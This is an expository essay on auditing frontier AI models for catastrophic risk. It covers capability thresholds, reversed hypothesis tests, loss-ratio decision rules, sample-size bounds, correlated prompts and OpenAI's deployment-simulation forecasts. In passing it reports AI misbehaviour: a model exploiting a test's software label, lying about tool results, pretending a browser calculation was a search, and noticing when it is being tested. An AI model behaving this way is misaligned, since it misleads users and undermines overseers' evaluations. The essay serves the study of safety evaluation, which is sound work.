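Developers write their capability thresholds in words. In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it can give novices "meaningful assistance" in creating known severe threats. It rates a model Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" by itself, or can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

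Anthropic similarly divides chemical and biological risk into CB-1, which covers help with known weapons, and CB-2, which covers help with novel ones. Vaccaro and colleagues quote the company's pledge to identify whether its models "significantly help" people deploy such weapons.

These thresholds mix claims about uplift, such as helping a novice, with claims about capability, such as completing the engineering cycle unaided. They also leave "meaningful", "many", "hardened" and "significantly" undefined, so someone has to choose a measurable cut-off.

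OpenAI calls its cut-offs "indicative thresholds". For one biology test, 12 PhD scientists answered questions about failed experiments, and OpenAI set the cut-off at their 80th percentile, 36.4%. With only 12 people, that is close to the third-best score. The 80th percentile is also a judgement, because the phrase "meaningful assistance" does not imply it. A model could beat most experts on written questions and still be little help to a novice in a laboratory, and OpenAI accepts that laboratory studies may change its conclusion. For three newer tests at the Critical level, it chose cut-offs after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says setting them is difficult.

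Even with a cut-off, the result can depend on how the auditor treats refusals. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% against a cut-off of 80%. Counting every refusal as correct, as OpenAI does to get a cautious upper bound, raises the score to 90%. The model may be able to answer some of the questions it refused, so the higher score is safer for a claim about capability.

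The judgement is broader still in cybersecurity. OpenAI describes how Astra broke out of a browser and chained several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system, and concludes that the evidence as a whole puts the model at Critical. Irregular, an outside security firm, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model improved substantially on easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none at the hardest level. These findings are compatible, but a different panel could have read "many hardened systems" more strictly and reached a different verdict.

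Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, treats a policy of this kind as a measuring instrument. The developer can't observe catastrophic risk, so it infers it from test scores and red-team results, then assigns the model a level. The instrument is valid if the levels reflect the real risk, and reliable if different evaluators would assign the same level.

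Kasirzadeh raises six objections to version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy:

- A group of models could be dangerous together even if each one is below the threshold.
- A model can contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, while the policy covers only devastation "directly caused by an AI model".
- The descriptions of the safety levels are open-ended.
- The quantitative thresholds lack a rigorous justification.
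- Red-teaming has fundamental limits as a way of assessing safety.
- Developers need to be accountable for wrongly placing a model at too low a level.

An auditor can only partly address the first two objections, by naming the other models and tools that the claim covers. The objections to vague levels and unjustified numbers are still strong in 2026, because some cut-offs depend on a survey of 14 people. But leaving the threshold in words would be worse, because the developer could then interpret it after seeing the results. It is better to publish the reasoning behind each number and set the number well below the level that would be intolerable.

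### Presuming that the threshold is crossed

For a catastrophic risk, the auditor should reverse the bias audit's presumption of "no problem" and use the null hypothesis that the model is at or over the threshold. The developer may then release the model only if the evidence rejects that hypothesis.

Suppose the threshold is a harm rate of 1%, and the auditor runs 100 independent trials without seeing any harm. In an ordinary test, the auditor finds nothing wrong. In the reversed test, the auditor calculates the probability that a model exactly at the threshold would produce the same clean result, which is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. That is far too high to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. With 300 clean trials, the probability is 4.9%, which is just low enough to reject it.

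The 5% is now the highest acceptable chance of wrongly certifying a model, and a developer who tests too little fails the audit instead of passing it.

But acceptable models will often fail too. A model with a harm rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, produces no harmful output in 300 trials only 22% of the time. A larger test that tolerates a few harmful outputs would pass it more often, so the developer has a reason to pay for more testing.

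Vaccaro and colleagues argue for a similar change of priorities in uplift studies, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. They recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, and an equivalence test before anyone claims that a model provides no uplift. When a study tests several hypotheses, they recommend only lenient corrections, because strict ones can hide real risks. The reversed test needs no such correction if a model must pass on every threshold. A model that exceeds even one threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that threshold, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

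### How strong the evidence has to be

The 5% level is a convention that doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur derives a rule that does. Let L be the loss from releasing a dangerous model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying an acceptable one. For example, if releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, L = 100.

Releasing the model is the better choice if its expected cost is no higher than the expected cost of delay:

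P(dangerous | evidence) × L ≤ P(acceptable | evidence) × 1.

Dividing both sides by P(acceptable | evidence) and by L gives

odds of danger after the evidence ≤ 1/L.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the evidence equal the prior odds (the odds before it) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The developer should therefore deploy only if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds of danger).

With L = 100 and even prior odds, the likelihood ratio must be at most 1/(100 × 1) = 0.01. If the prior odds of danger are 1 to 9, meaning a 10% chance, it must be at most 1/(100 × 1/9) = 0.09. In both cases, the developer releases only if the probability of danger, given the evidence, is no more than about 1%. L alone determines this threshold, so a lower prior only reduces how strong the evidence must be to meet it.

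| L | Even odds | 1 to 9 | 1 to 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.099 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0099 |

If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.90 = 0.11. That is too high for either prior, since even odds require 0.01 and odds of 1 to 9 require 0.09. Two independent failures give 0.012, which is low enough for odds of 1 to 9 but not for even odds. Three give 0.0014, which is low enough for both.

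The rule is also stricter than the reversed test. In that test, 300 clean trials were enough to reject a harm rate of 1% at the 5% level. But a dangerous model with a 1% harm rate produces 300 clean trials 4.9% of the time, and an acceptable model with a 0.5% harm rate produces them 22% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only 0.22. The number of trials needed to reach 0.01 depends on the harm rate and becomes very large for rare harms.

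Developers can also release a model with stronger safeguards. Suppose a needless delay causes a loss of 1 unit and a missed danger a loss of 100, while safeguards add a loss of 0.2 but reduce the loss from a dangerous model to 10. Expected loss is then lowest for unprotected release if the probability of danger is below about 0.2%, for protected release from there to about 7%, and for delay above that. Good safeguards therefore make release reasonable on weaker evidence of safety, as long as someone has tested the safeguards too.

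### Who should set L and the prior

The developer earns the revenue from an early release, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. A developer that counts only its own losses will set L too low. A government or regulator that answers to the people at risk is better placed to set it. It can't just pick an enormous number, because delay can also harm the public, for instance if the model would have helped defenders find security flaws before attackers did.

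The prior should rest on facts that the developer knows best, but the developer benefits from a low prior. An independent panel could instead set it from the record of earlier models before seeing the new results. For example, after GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's network in every completed run, an even chance that its successor could do the same would have been an unreasonably low prior. The panel must not use a test result to set the prior if the auditor will count that result again as evidence. Defaulting to even odds is also a strong assumption, because across ten independent dangers it implies a 99.9% chance that the model has at least one.

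The prior odds and the relative harm of the two errors are both guesses, and for an unprecedented harm they may be poor ones. But anyone who releases a model is implicitly assuming some combination of them. If the prior odds that the model is dangerous are even and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, release makes sense only if a missed catastrophe is at most twice as bad as a needless delay, a position few developers would defend in public.

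The auditor can also show how much the guesses matter. Suppose reasonable people put L between 100 and 1,000, and the prior odds between 1 to 9 and even. The required likelihood ratio then ranges from 0.001 to 0.09. A result of 0.0005 should satisfy everyone, while 0.5 is too high for anyone to accept. If the result is 0.02, the auditor should report that the decision depends on whose guess is right.

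The objection is hardest to answer when L is extremely large. If L is one million and the odds are even, the likelihood ratio must be one in a million, and no auditor can be that confident in the test itself. If there is a 1% chance that the test is broken in a way that would pass any model, a dangerous model has at least a 1% chance of passing. The likelihood ratio then can't fall below 0.01 however many trials the auditor runs, so test results alone can't justify release when the potential harm is that large.

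### What to fix before testing

Before seeing any results, the auditor should preregister the test, which means recording the plan in a dated form that others can check. Kaur recommends this, as do Vaccaro and colleagues. The plan must specify at least four things.

The first is the claim, including the exact version of the model, its tools, its instructions and whether its safeguards are on. AISI's figures of 12.0% and 0.4% show how much a developer could gain by choosing the instructions afterwards.

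The trial unit is what counts as one independent trial. According to Kaur, an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer, has run one trial, and a second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Kaur's example of an unclear unit is Anthropic's report that Claude 2 gave harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, so they scored 1,640 answers. Four in 328 is the rate per prompt, but users receive individual answers, and readers can't calculate the rate per answer from what Anthropic published.

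Along with the cut-off, the auditor sets rules for handling refusals, ambiguous outputs and faulty tests. OpenAI found that some interim versions of Astra had inferred from a label in one biology test's software that only one of the five options was correct. It retired that test and one other, but still published the results. An auditor who finds a faulty test partway through should likewise drop it but publish its results, so that readers can see whether dropping it changed the verdict.

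The stopping rule determines when testing ends. If a model exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing, and the developer may repeat the whole test after each failure, the model has a 23% chance of passing within five attempts. AISI has released a tool that keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough. That is a reasonable basis for stopping, unlike the first favourable result of an ordinary significance test.

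The likelihood ratio allows more flexibility, because an auditor can recalculate it after every trial and stop as soon as it reaches 0.01. A dangerous model will still pass at most 1% of the time, by Ville's inequality. This works only if the auditor counts every trial and specified beforehand what rates a dangerous and an acceptable model would have. If the developer changes the model partway through, the count starts again.

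A public plan could reveal which dangerous abilities the auditor is looking for and how. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest that government AI institutes keep the plans in restricted archives and have independent experts review the methods before data collection begins.

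## How many trials, and what a clean result proves

Once the claim, the trial unit and the cut-off are fixed, the auditor has to choose the number of trials, and should work out in advance what a clean result would prove.

### The rule of three

If each of n independent trials ends in harm with probability p, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest harm rate that is still plausible after a clean result, the auditor sets this chance to 5%:

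(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This shortcut is the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. A model with a harm rate above 3/n would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate. After 520 clean trials, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. After 10,000 clean trials, it is 0.03%, so the model could still produce about 300 harmful outputs in a million matching requests. The auditor would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million.

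Matching requests are those from the same prompt distribution as the test, with the same tools, instructions and scoring. Kaur shows why this matters with an extreme case in which the prompts that bring out the harm make up almost none of the test population but nearly all of what users send. A clean result is then compatible with a harm rate close to 100% in use.

The rule of three approximates one end of the Clopper-Pearson interval, the exact confidence interval for a count of events in independent trials. The interval leaves out any rate that would make a count as low as the observed one, or as high, too improbable. After a clean result, its lower end is zero and its upper end is

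1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 520 trials this gives 0.574%, against 0.577% from the rule of three. A two-sided interval allows a 2.5% error probability at each end, so its upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 0.71%. The auditor should state whether a reported bound is one-sided or two-sided.

A test that produces a few harmful outputs can still give a useful bound. With many trials, the one-sided bound is about 4.7/n after one harmful output, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. An auditor who wants to certify a rate below three in 10,000 needs about 10,000 trials if no harmful outputs are allowed, or 15,800 if one is allowed. A model with a true rate of one in 20,000 passes the smaller test 61% of the time and the larger one 81%.

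### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

Unlike an upper bound, the likelihood ratio accounts for how often an acceptable model would produce the same result. Kaur derives it for clean results in a July 2026 preprint from the research lab of APIsec, a security company. The mathematics is elementary and easy to check, but the harm rates are assumptions.

Suppose a dangerous model has harm rate p and an acceptable one has a lower rate, rp. Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5, because a halving is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then

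[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

If the rate is one in 1,000 for a dangerous model and one in 2,000 for a safe one, a clean result on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. An auditor who started with even odds that the model was dangerous would now put the probability at 44%. If the rates are one in 100 and one in 200, the same result has a likelihood ratio of 0.07, and the probability drops to 7%.

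To find the number of trials needed for a likelihood ratio of τ or lower, the auditor takes logarithms and solves for n:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)].

The loss-ratio rule gives τ. Kaur also calculates the sample size for a simpler standard, which limits the reversed test's chance of false certification to 5%. This standard requires ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) trials.

| Standard for a clean result | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
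|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of 0.5 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Likelihood ratio of 0.1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Likelihood ratio of 0.01 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials. The likelihood-ratio figures in the table also depend on r. All of them would be about half as large if an acceptable model never produced the harm (r = 0), and about five times as large if it produced the harm at 90% of the dangerous model's rate (r = 0.9).

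The next table gives Kaur's false-certification probabilities, the chance that a model with each harm rate passes a test that permits no harmful output.

| True harm rate | 250 trials | 520 | 2,100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
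| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur then assumes that nobody will run more than 100,000 independent prompts for one kind of harm. With that limit, if the dangerous rate is below about one in 72,000, a clean result lowers the odds of danger by less than half. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular biological or chemical harm is that rare, because the rates are contested and mostly unmeasured. The limit is also a guess, and a developer with cheap, short prompts could exceed it. But the number of prompts needed still rises in proportion to the rarity of the harm, and only methods that target rare events more directly can avoid that.

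A stricter scoring rule can also reduce the number of trials. If the grader also counts borderline answers, the harm rate goes up and fewer trials are enough. The claim then changes from "the model rarely gives a working protocol" to "the model rarely gives anything close to one". The new claim is stronger if every working protocol also counts as a borderline answer, but an acceptable model may fail to meet it.

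### One harmful output against none

Kaur finds that one observed failure can be more or less informative than a run of successes, depending on the harm rate, although people tend to assume that the failure is always more informative. The table compares the likelihood ratios of the two results for 520 prompts when the acceptable model has half the dangerous model's harm rate.

| Dangerous model's harm rate | No harmful output | One harmful output |
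|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 1.995 |

At one in 1,000, a harmful output multiplies the odds of danger by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by only 1.30, so the failure is the stronger evidence. At one in 100, the clean result is stronger. The two are equally strong at a rate of about

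ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)],

which is one in 750 for 520 prompts and about one in 144,000 for 100,000 prompts.

When the dangerous rate is high, one harmful output in 520 trials is evidence that the model is acceptable. A dangerous model with a rate of one in 100 would produce about five harmful outputs, and an acceptable one between two and three, so a single output fits the acceptable model better. This is true for dangerous rates above about one in 375, which is twice the rate at which a clean result and a single harmful output are equally strong evidence.

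The comparison applies only to claims about rates. A single reproducible success is still strong evidence of a capability, so an auditor testing both kinds of claim has to count it toward both.

### Eight public test suites

Kaur applies these formulas to eight widely used evaluation suites, using only the number of items in each and an assumed harm rate. The results therefore describe what a test of that size can detect, not whether its prompts are good. The suites also measure different things. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to check whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions (2,100 in the version Kaur counts). Kaur argues that they can be put on one scale because developers cite them all to support the same kind of claim about deployment.

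Seven of the eight suites have the 299 items needed to certify a single model at a harm rate of one in 100 while keeping false certification below 5%. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is also large enough to reach a likelihood ratio of 0.1. Comparing two models takes more prompts. The suites' power to detect a drop from one in 100 to one in 200 ranges from 15% for XSTest to 59% for SafetyBench, and reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. Half of the suites have adequate power to detect a drop from 8% to 4%.

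The suites are much too small for rarer harms. If the harm rate is one in 1,000, a dangerous model would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench and 73% of the time on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT. If the rate is one in 10,000, limiting false certification to 5% takes 14 times the number of items in SafetyBench, the largest suite. A developer with a clean result on AdvBench could still publish the upper bound of one in 174, which Kaur recommends instead of stating only that no harmful outputs appeared.

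Any assumed rate near one in 100 leads to roughly the same conclusions. However, these conclusions depend on the trials being independent, which they aren't in most benchmarks.

### Correlated prompts

Benchmark prompts often come from a modest number of templates, with many variations on each. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others, so 25 versions carry less information than 25 unrelated requests. The standard correction is the design effect,

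1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike the results are within a template. If ρ is 0, the prompts are as good as independent. If it is 1, every prompt from a template gives the same result, and the design effect is m. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information.

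With 25 prompts per template (m = 25) and a within-template correlation of ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one. For example, 10,000 prompts from 400 templates give about as much information as 2,900 independent prompts. The upper bound after a clean result therefore rises from about 300 harmful outputs per million to about 1,000.

Kaur warns that the design effect is an approximation based on variances, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own harm rate. For the same 400 templates and the same ρ, the beta-binomial model gives a bound of about 600 in a million. The simple calculation is too optimistic by either method, but the design effect overcorrects in this case.

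After a clean result, the auditor also can't estimate ρ from the harm counts, because every template has a count of zero. The auditor can take ρ from earlier tests that produced harm, or from a finer score, such as a rating of how close each answer came to being harmful. If neither is available, the cautious choice is to count each template as one trial. The 400 templates then give an upper bound of 0.75%, or 7,500 harmful outputs per million.

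GPT-6 Astra falsified no data labels in 20,000 runs, but all of those runs used the same simulated research task. They support an upper bound of about one in 6,700 on the falsification rate for that task and prompt, but amount to little more than one trial for research tasks in general.

Anthropic's 2023 figures for Claude 2 show how much information is lost when the trial unit is unclear. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and flagged four of the prompts. Kaur calculates an informative 95% interval for the rate per prompt, 0.33% to 3.09%, but readers can only work out limits for the rate per answer. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five answers was harmful, then between four and 20 of the 1,640 answers were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.22%. Anthropic also noted in its model card that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its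 sampled answers, so the answers to a prompt were clearly not independent.

Anthropic is clearer about the unit in its summary of tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from September 2026. It ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. To calculate the effective sample size, a reader needs to know how many different scenarios the sessions used and how similar the results were within each scenario.

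### The limit from software reliability

Engineers of safety-critical software faced the same problem decades ago. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that, under a flat prior, which gives every possible failure rate equal weight, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one.

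The version for separate trials takes a few lines. Suppose every harm rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely before testing. The average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all these rates is 1/(n + 1), which is the chance of n clean trials. The chance of n + m clean trials is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that m more trials will be clean after n clean ones:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

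After n clean trials, the chance that the next m are also clean is just over one half if m equals n. After 10,000 clean trials, the chance that the next million are also clean is about 1%, and the auditor can be 95% confident of a clean run for only about the next 530. If users send the model 10,000 requests an hour that match the audit's trials, a clean audit of that size leaves about a 50% chance that the first hour after release will also be clean.

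The flat prior is unrealistic, as Littlewood and Strigini admit, since it puts half its weight on harm rates above 50%. But 10,000 clean trials rule out such rates almost completely, so that part of the prior barely affects the result. The 95% upper bound from a flat prior is almost identical to the one from the rule of three, which needs no prior.

The paper grew out of requirements for failure probabilities below one in a billion per hour, as Littlewood and Strigini recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Even at one in a billion, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years. Widely used language models are in a similar position, because a harm rate of one in a million means about 1,000 harmful outputs in a billion requests.

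In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such a requirement. If a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Observing a single failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

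Butler and Finelli found one exception, which is relevant to language models. A system that rarely receives inputs in use may be testable if testers can run it quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a month would take 16 days to test to the same standard, while one that receives an input every second would take 114,000 years. A language model can answer many short prompts in parallel, so testers can run a million of them without waiting years. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. A popular model also receives so many requests that a million tests may cover only a short period after release.

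The exception helps much less with long agent runs. If all 122 runs that AISI carried out with live internet access had been clean, the upper bound would still have been 2.4%.

### Whether evidence about development can tighten the bound

Observers have some evidence about a system before they test it. Engineers, for example, trust a new bridge partly because they understand the theory behind it and have built similar ones. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence counts, but calculate that it usually adds little. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects and the observer started with a flat prior on its success rate, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is about 8%, assuming that the new project is just like the old ones.

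Littlewood and Strigini find that combining a good development record with a long failure-free test helps, but not dramatically. In one of their examples, the requirement is a median time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts 1,000 hours. To conclude that the requirement is met, the observer must have believed before the test that the system had almost an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, so the conclusion rests almost entirely on that prior belief.

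Similarly, an auditor who has run 10,000 clean trials on a language model would need prior evidence equivalent to almost three million more to claim with 95% confidence that its harm rate is below one in a million. Safety engineers have been reluctant to draw such conclusions from development records. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

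Frontier models are also poorly suited to this kind of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider it strongest when designs are simple, each new version changes little and engineers understand how the parts interact. Developers can't yet predict a large model's behaviour from its design, and new frontier models are meant to do things their predecessors couldn't. An auditor who relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's record on AISI's hardened network, for example, would have badly misjudged GPT-6 Astra.

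Fixing failures as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a command-and-control system in which the estimated average time to failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose 11.7-fold. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. A developer who trains a model to refuse each harmful request that testers discover should expect the same pattern. Because a fix can also introduce a new fault, clean trials from before the latest round of training are weak evidence about the released model.

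Another version of the reply relies on layers of protection. Suppose a model fails to refuse one dangerous request in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If the two fail independently, only one dangerous request in a million gets through. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested this kind of assumption on 27 separately written versions of one program. Over a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A disguised request could also get past both the model and the filter. Confirming that the layers fail independently at such low rates would take at least as much testing as measuring the combined failure rate. The auditor should therefore test the layers together and claim only what that test supports.

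Development evidence is more useful for showing that a model lacks an ability. If a small model fails the easy steps of an attack even after skilled elicitation, there is good reason to think it can't complete the whole attack. Engineers reason similarly when they test a structure under heavier loads than it will carry in use.

Ordinary trials that come back clean do little to distinguish a model that can't produce a harm from one that produces it very rarely. Suppose an auditor gives even odds to two possibilities: the model can't produce the harm at all, or it can, and every harm rate is equally likely. After 10,000 clean trials, the odds that it can't are about 10,000 to 1, but almost entirely because the trials have ruled out high rates. If the alternative is instead a model that produces the harm once in 100,000 requests, the same trials raise the probability of inability only from 50%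 to 52.5%. To tell that model from one that can't produce the harm, the auditor needs a test that elicits the ability, and a positive control to show that the test works.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on the software failing extremely rarely. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. Any further protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms. A developer could similarly cap the reliability it assumes for a language model's refusals and rely on restricted access or outside controls for any further protection.

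## Estimating harm rates from realistic traffic with an imperfect grader

An audit that finds no harm puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for requests drawn from the same population as the test prompts. A model's harm rate in deployment is an average over the kinds of request it receives, weighted by how common each is. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds 5% of the time, and all other requests produce harm once in a million. The overall rate is then about six in a million, and attackers account for five of the six. An auditor whose prompts included no attacks would estimate the rate at one in a million, and running more prompts of the same kind would not correct the error.

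### How far benchmarks are from real queries

Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by shared words and by numerical representations of meaning. On these measures, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 and 0.19 to one another, but only 0.057 and 0.055 to the real queries. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so a model that does well on both hasn't been tested on anything close to a representative sample of real use.

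This doesn't make the benchmarks bad tests of resistance to attack, because most real queries are harmless and a set of attacks ought to look different from them. The benchmarks may be close to what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against. Kaur would rather see researchers build one than enlarge the existing benchmarks. That seems the right priority for catastrophic misuse, because the harm depends almost entirely on what attackers send.

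### OpenAI's deployment simulation

For ordinary use, a developer can draw test prompts from its own past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this in five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an existing model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes everything after it.
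2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list and freezes a grader for each one. The grader is an AI model with a fixed prompt that decides whether a reply counts. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for the released model.
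5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate and extremism, and the other nine mostly covered deception, such as lying about a tool's results.

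The main test was a set of forecasts for GPT-5.4. The team registered them on March 6, before the release, but replaced them on April 20 after making the simulation more realistic. By then the model was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts were therefore blind to the results, although the team did not produce them before release. Five of the 20 categories give an idea of how they turned out, in flagged replies per 100,000:

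| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's most favourable result is in predicting whether a rate will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared it with Challenging Prompts, a test set of past conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). The cases come from three releases and cover only disallowed content. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in extremism, where neither the old model nor the new one gave an unsafe reply to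 its prompts, so the test predicted no change.

Counting only large changes makes the simulation look more accurate than it would be in practice, because a developer can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The simulation did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). Its error was smaller in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. For example, it correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose.

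The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast predicted a steep fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's conversations through GPT-5.4. Most of the large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, not from changes in what users asked. The team estimates that a perfect simulation of the real environment would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold.

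OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases. An auditor could work with errors of that size, but the occasional 21-fold error is a more serious problem because the forecast doesn't indicate which category it will affect.

### New behaviours and test awareness

The audit step is meant to catch misbehaviour that nobody thought to measure. When the team audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, it found no new kind of misbehaviour. It had calculated beforehand that this result could rule out any new behaviour in more than 0.00286% of replies, or about one in 35,000. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 examples on average, and fewer than ten only 0.5% of the time. The calculation allows for up to ten new behaviours and assumes that the audit never misses one that appears at least ten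 times. The only evidence for that assumption is one case, calculator hacking, which the audit would have caught before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

The simulation is more convincing as a way to keep a model from noticing that it is being tested. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It labelled 99% to 100% of traditional evaluations as tests, largely because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 also reasoned about oversight in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, compared with 62% to 76% of runs in two groups of alignment tests.

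Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from replaying 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data, and correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time. That is good enough for a rough check on a developer's figures.

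### What replayed traffic leaves out

OpenAI sampled only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data. It excluded its enterprise product, its coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and the API. Someone planning an attack has good reasons to use the API or a temporary chat, or to opt out of data sharing, so the sample probably contains an even smaller share of attackers than OpenAI's traffic as a whole.

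Attackers who do appear in the sample were writing to an older model. The simulation regenerates one reply and stops, so it can't show what an attacker would have tried after a refusal. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting ordinary misbehaviour, where users have less reason to keep rewording a request.

New uses are missing for a similar reason. Few people will ask a model to plan a network intrusion if it obviously can't, but more may ask once a better model comes out. None of the 20 categories is specific to biological weapons or cyberattacks either.

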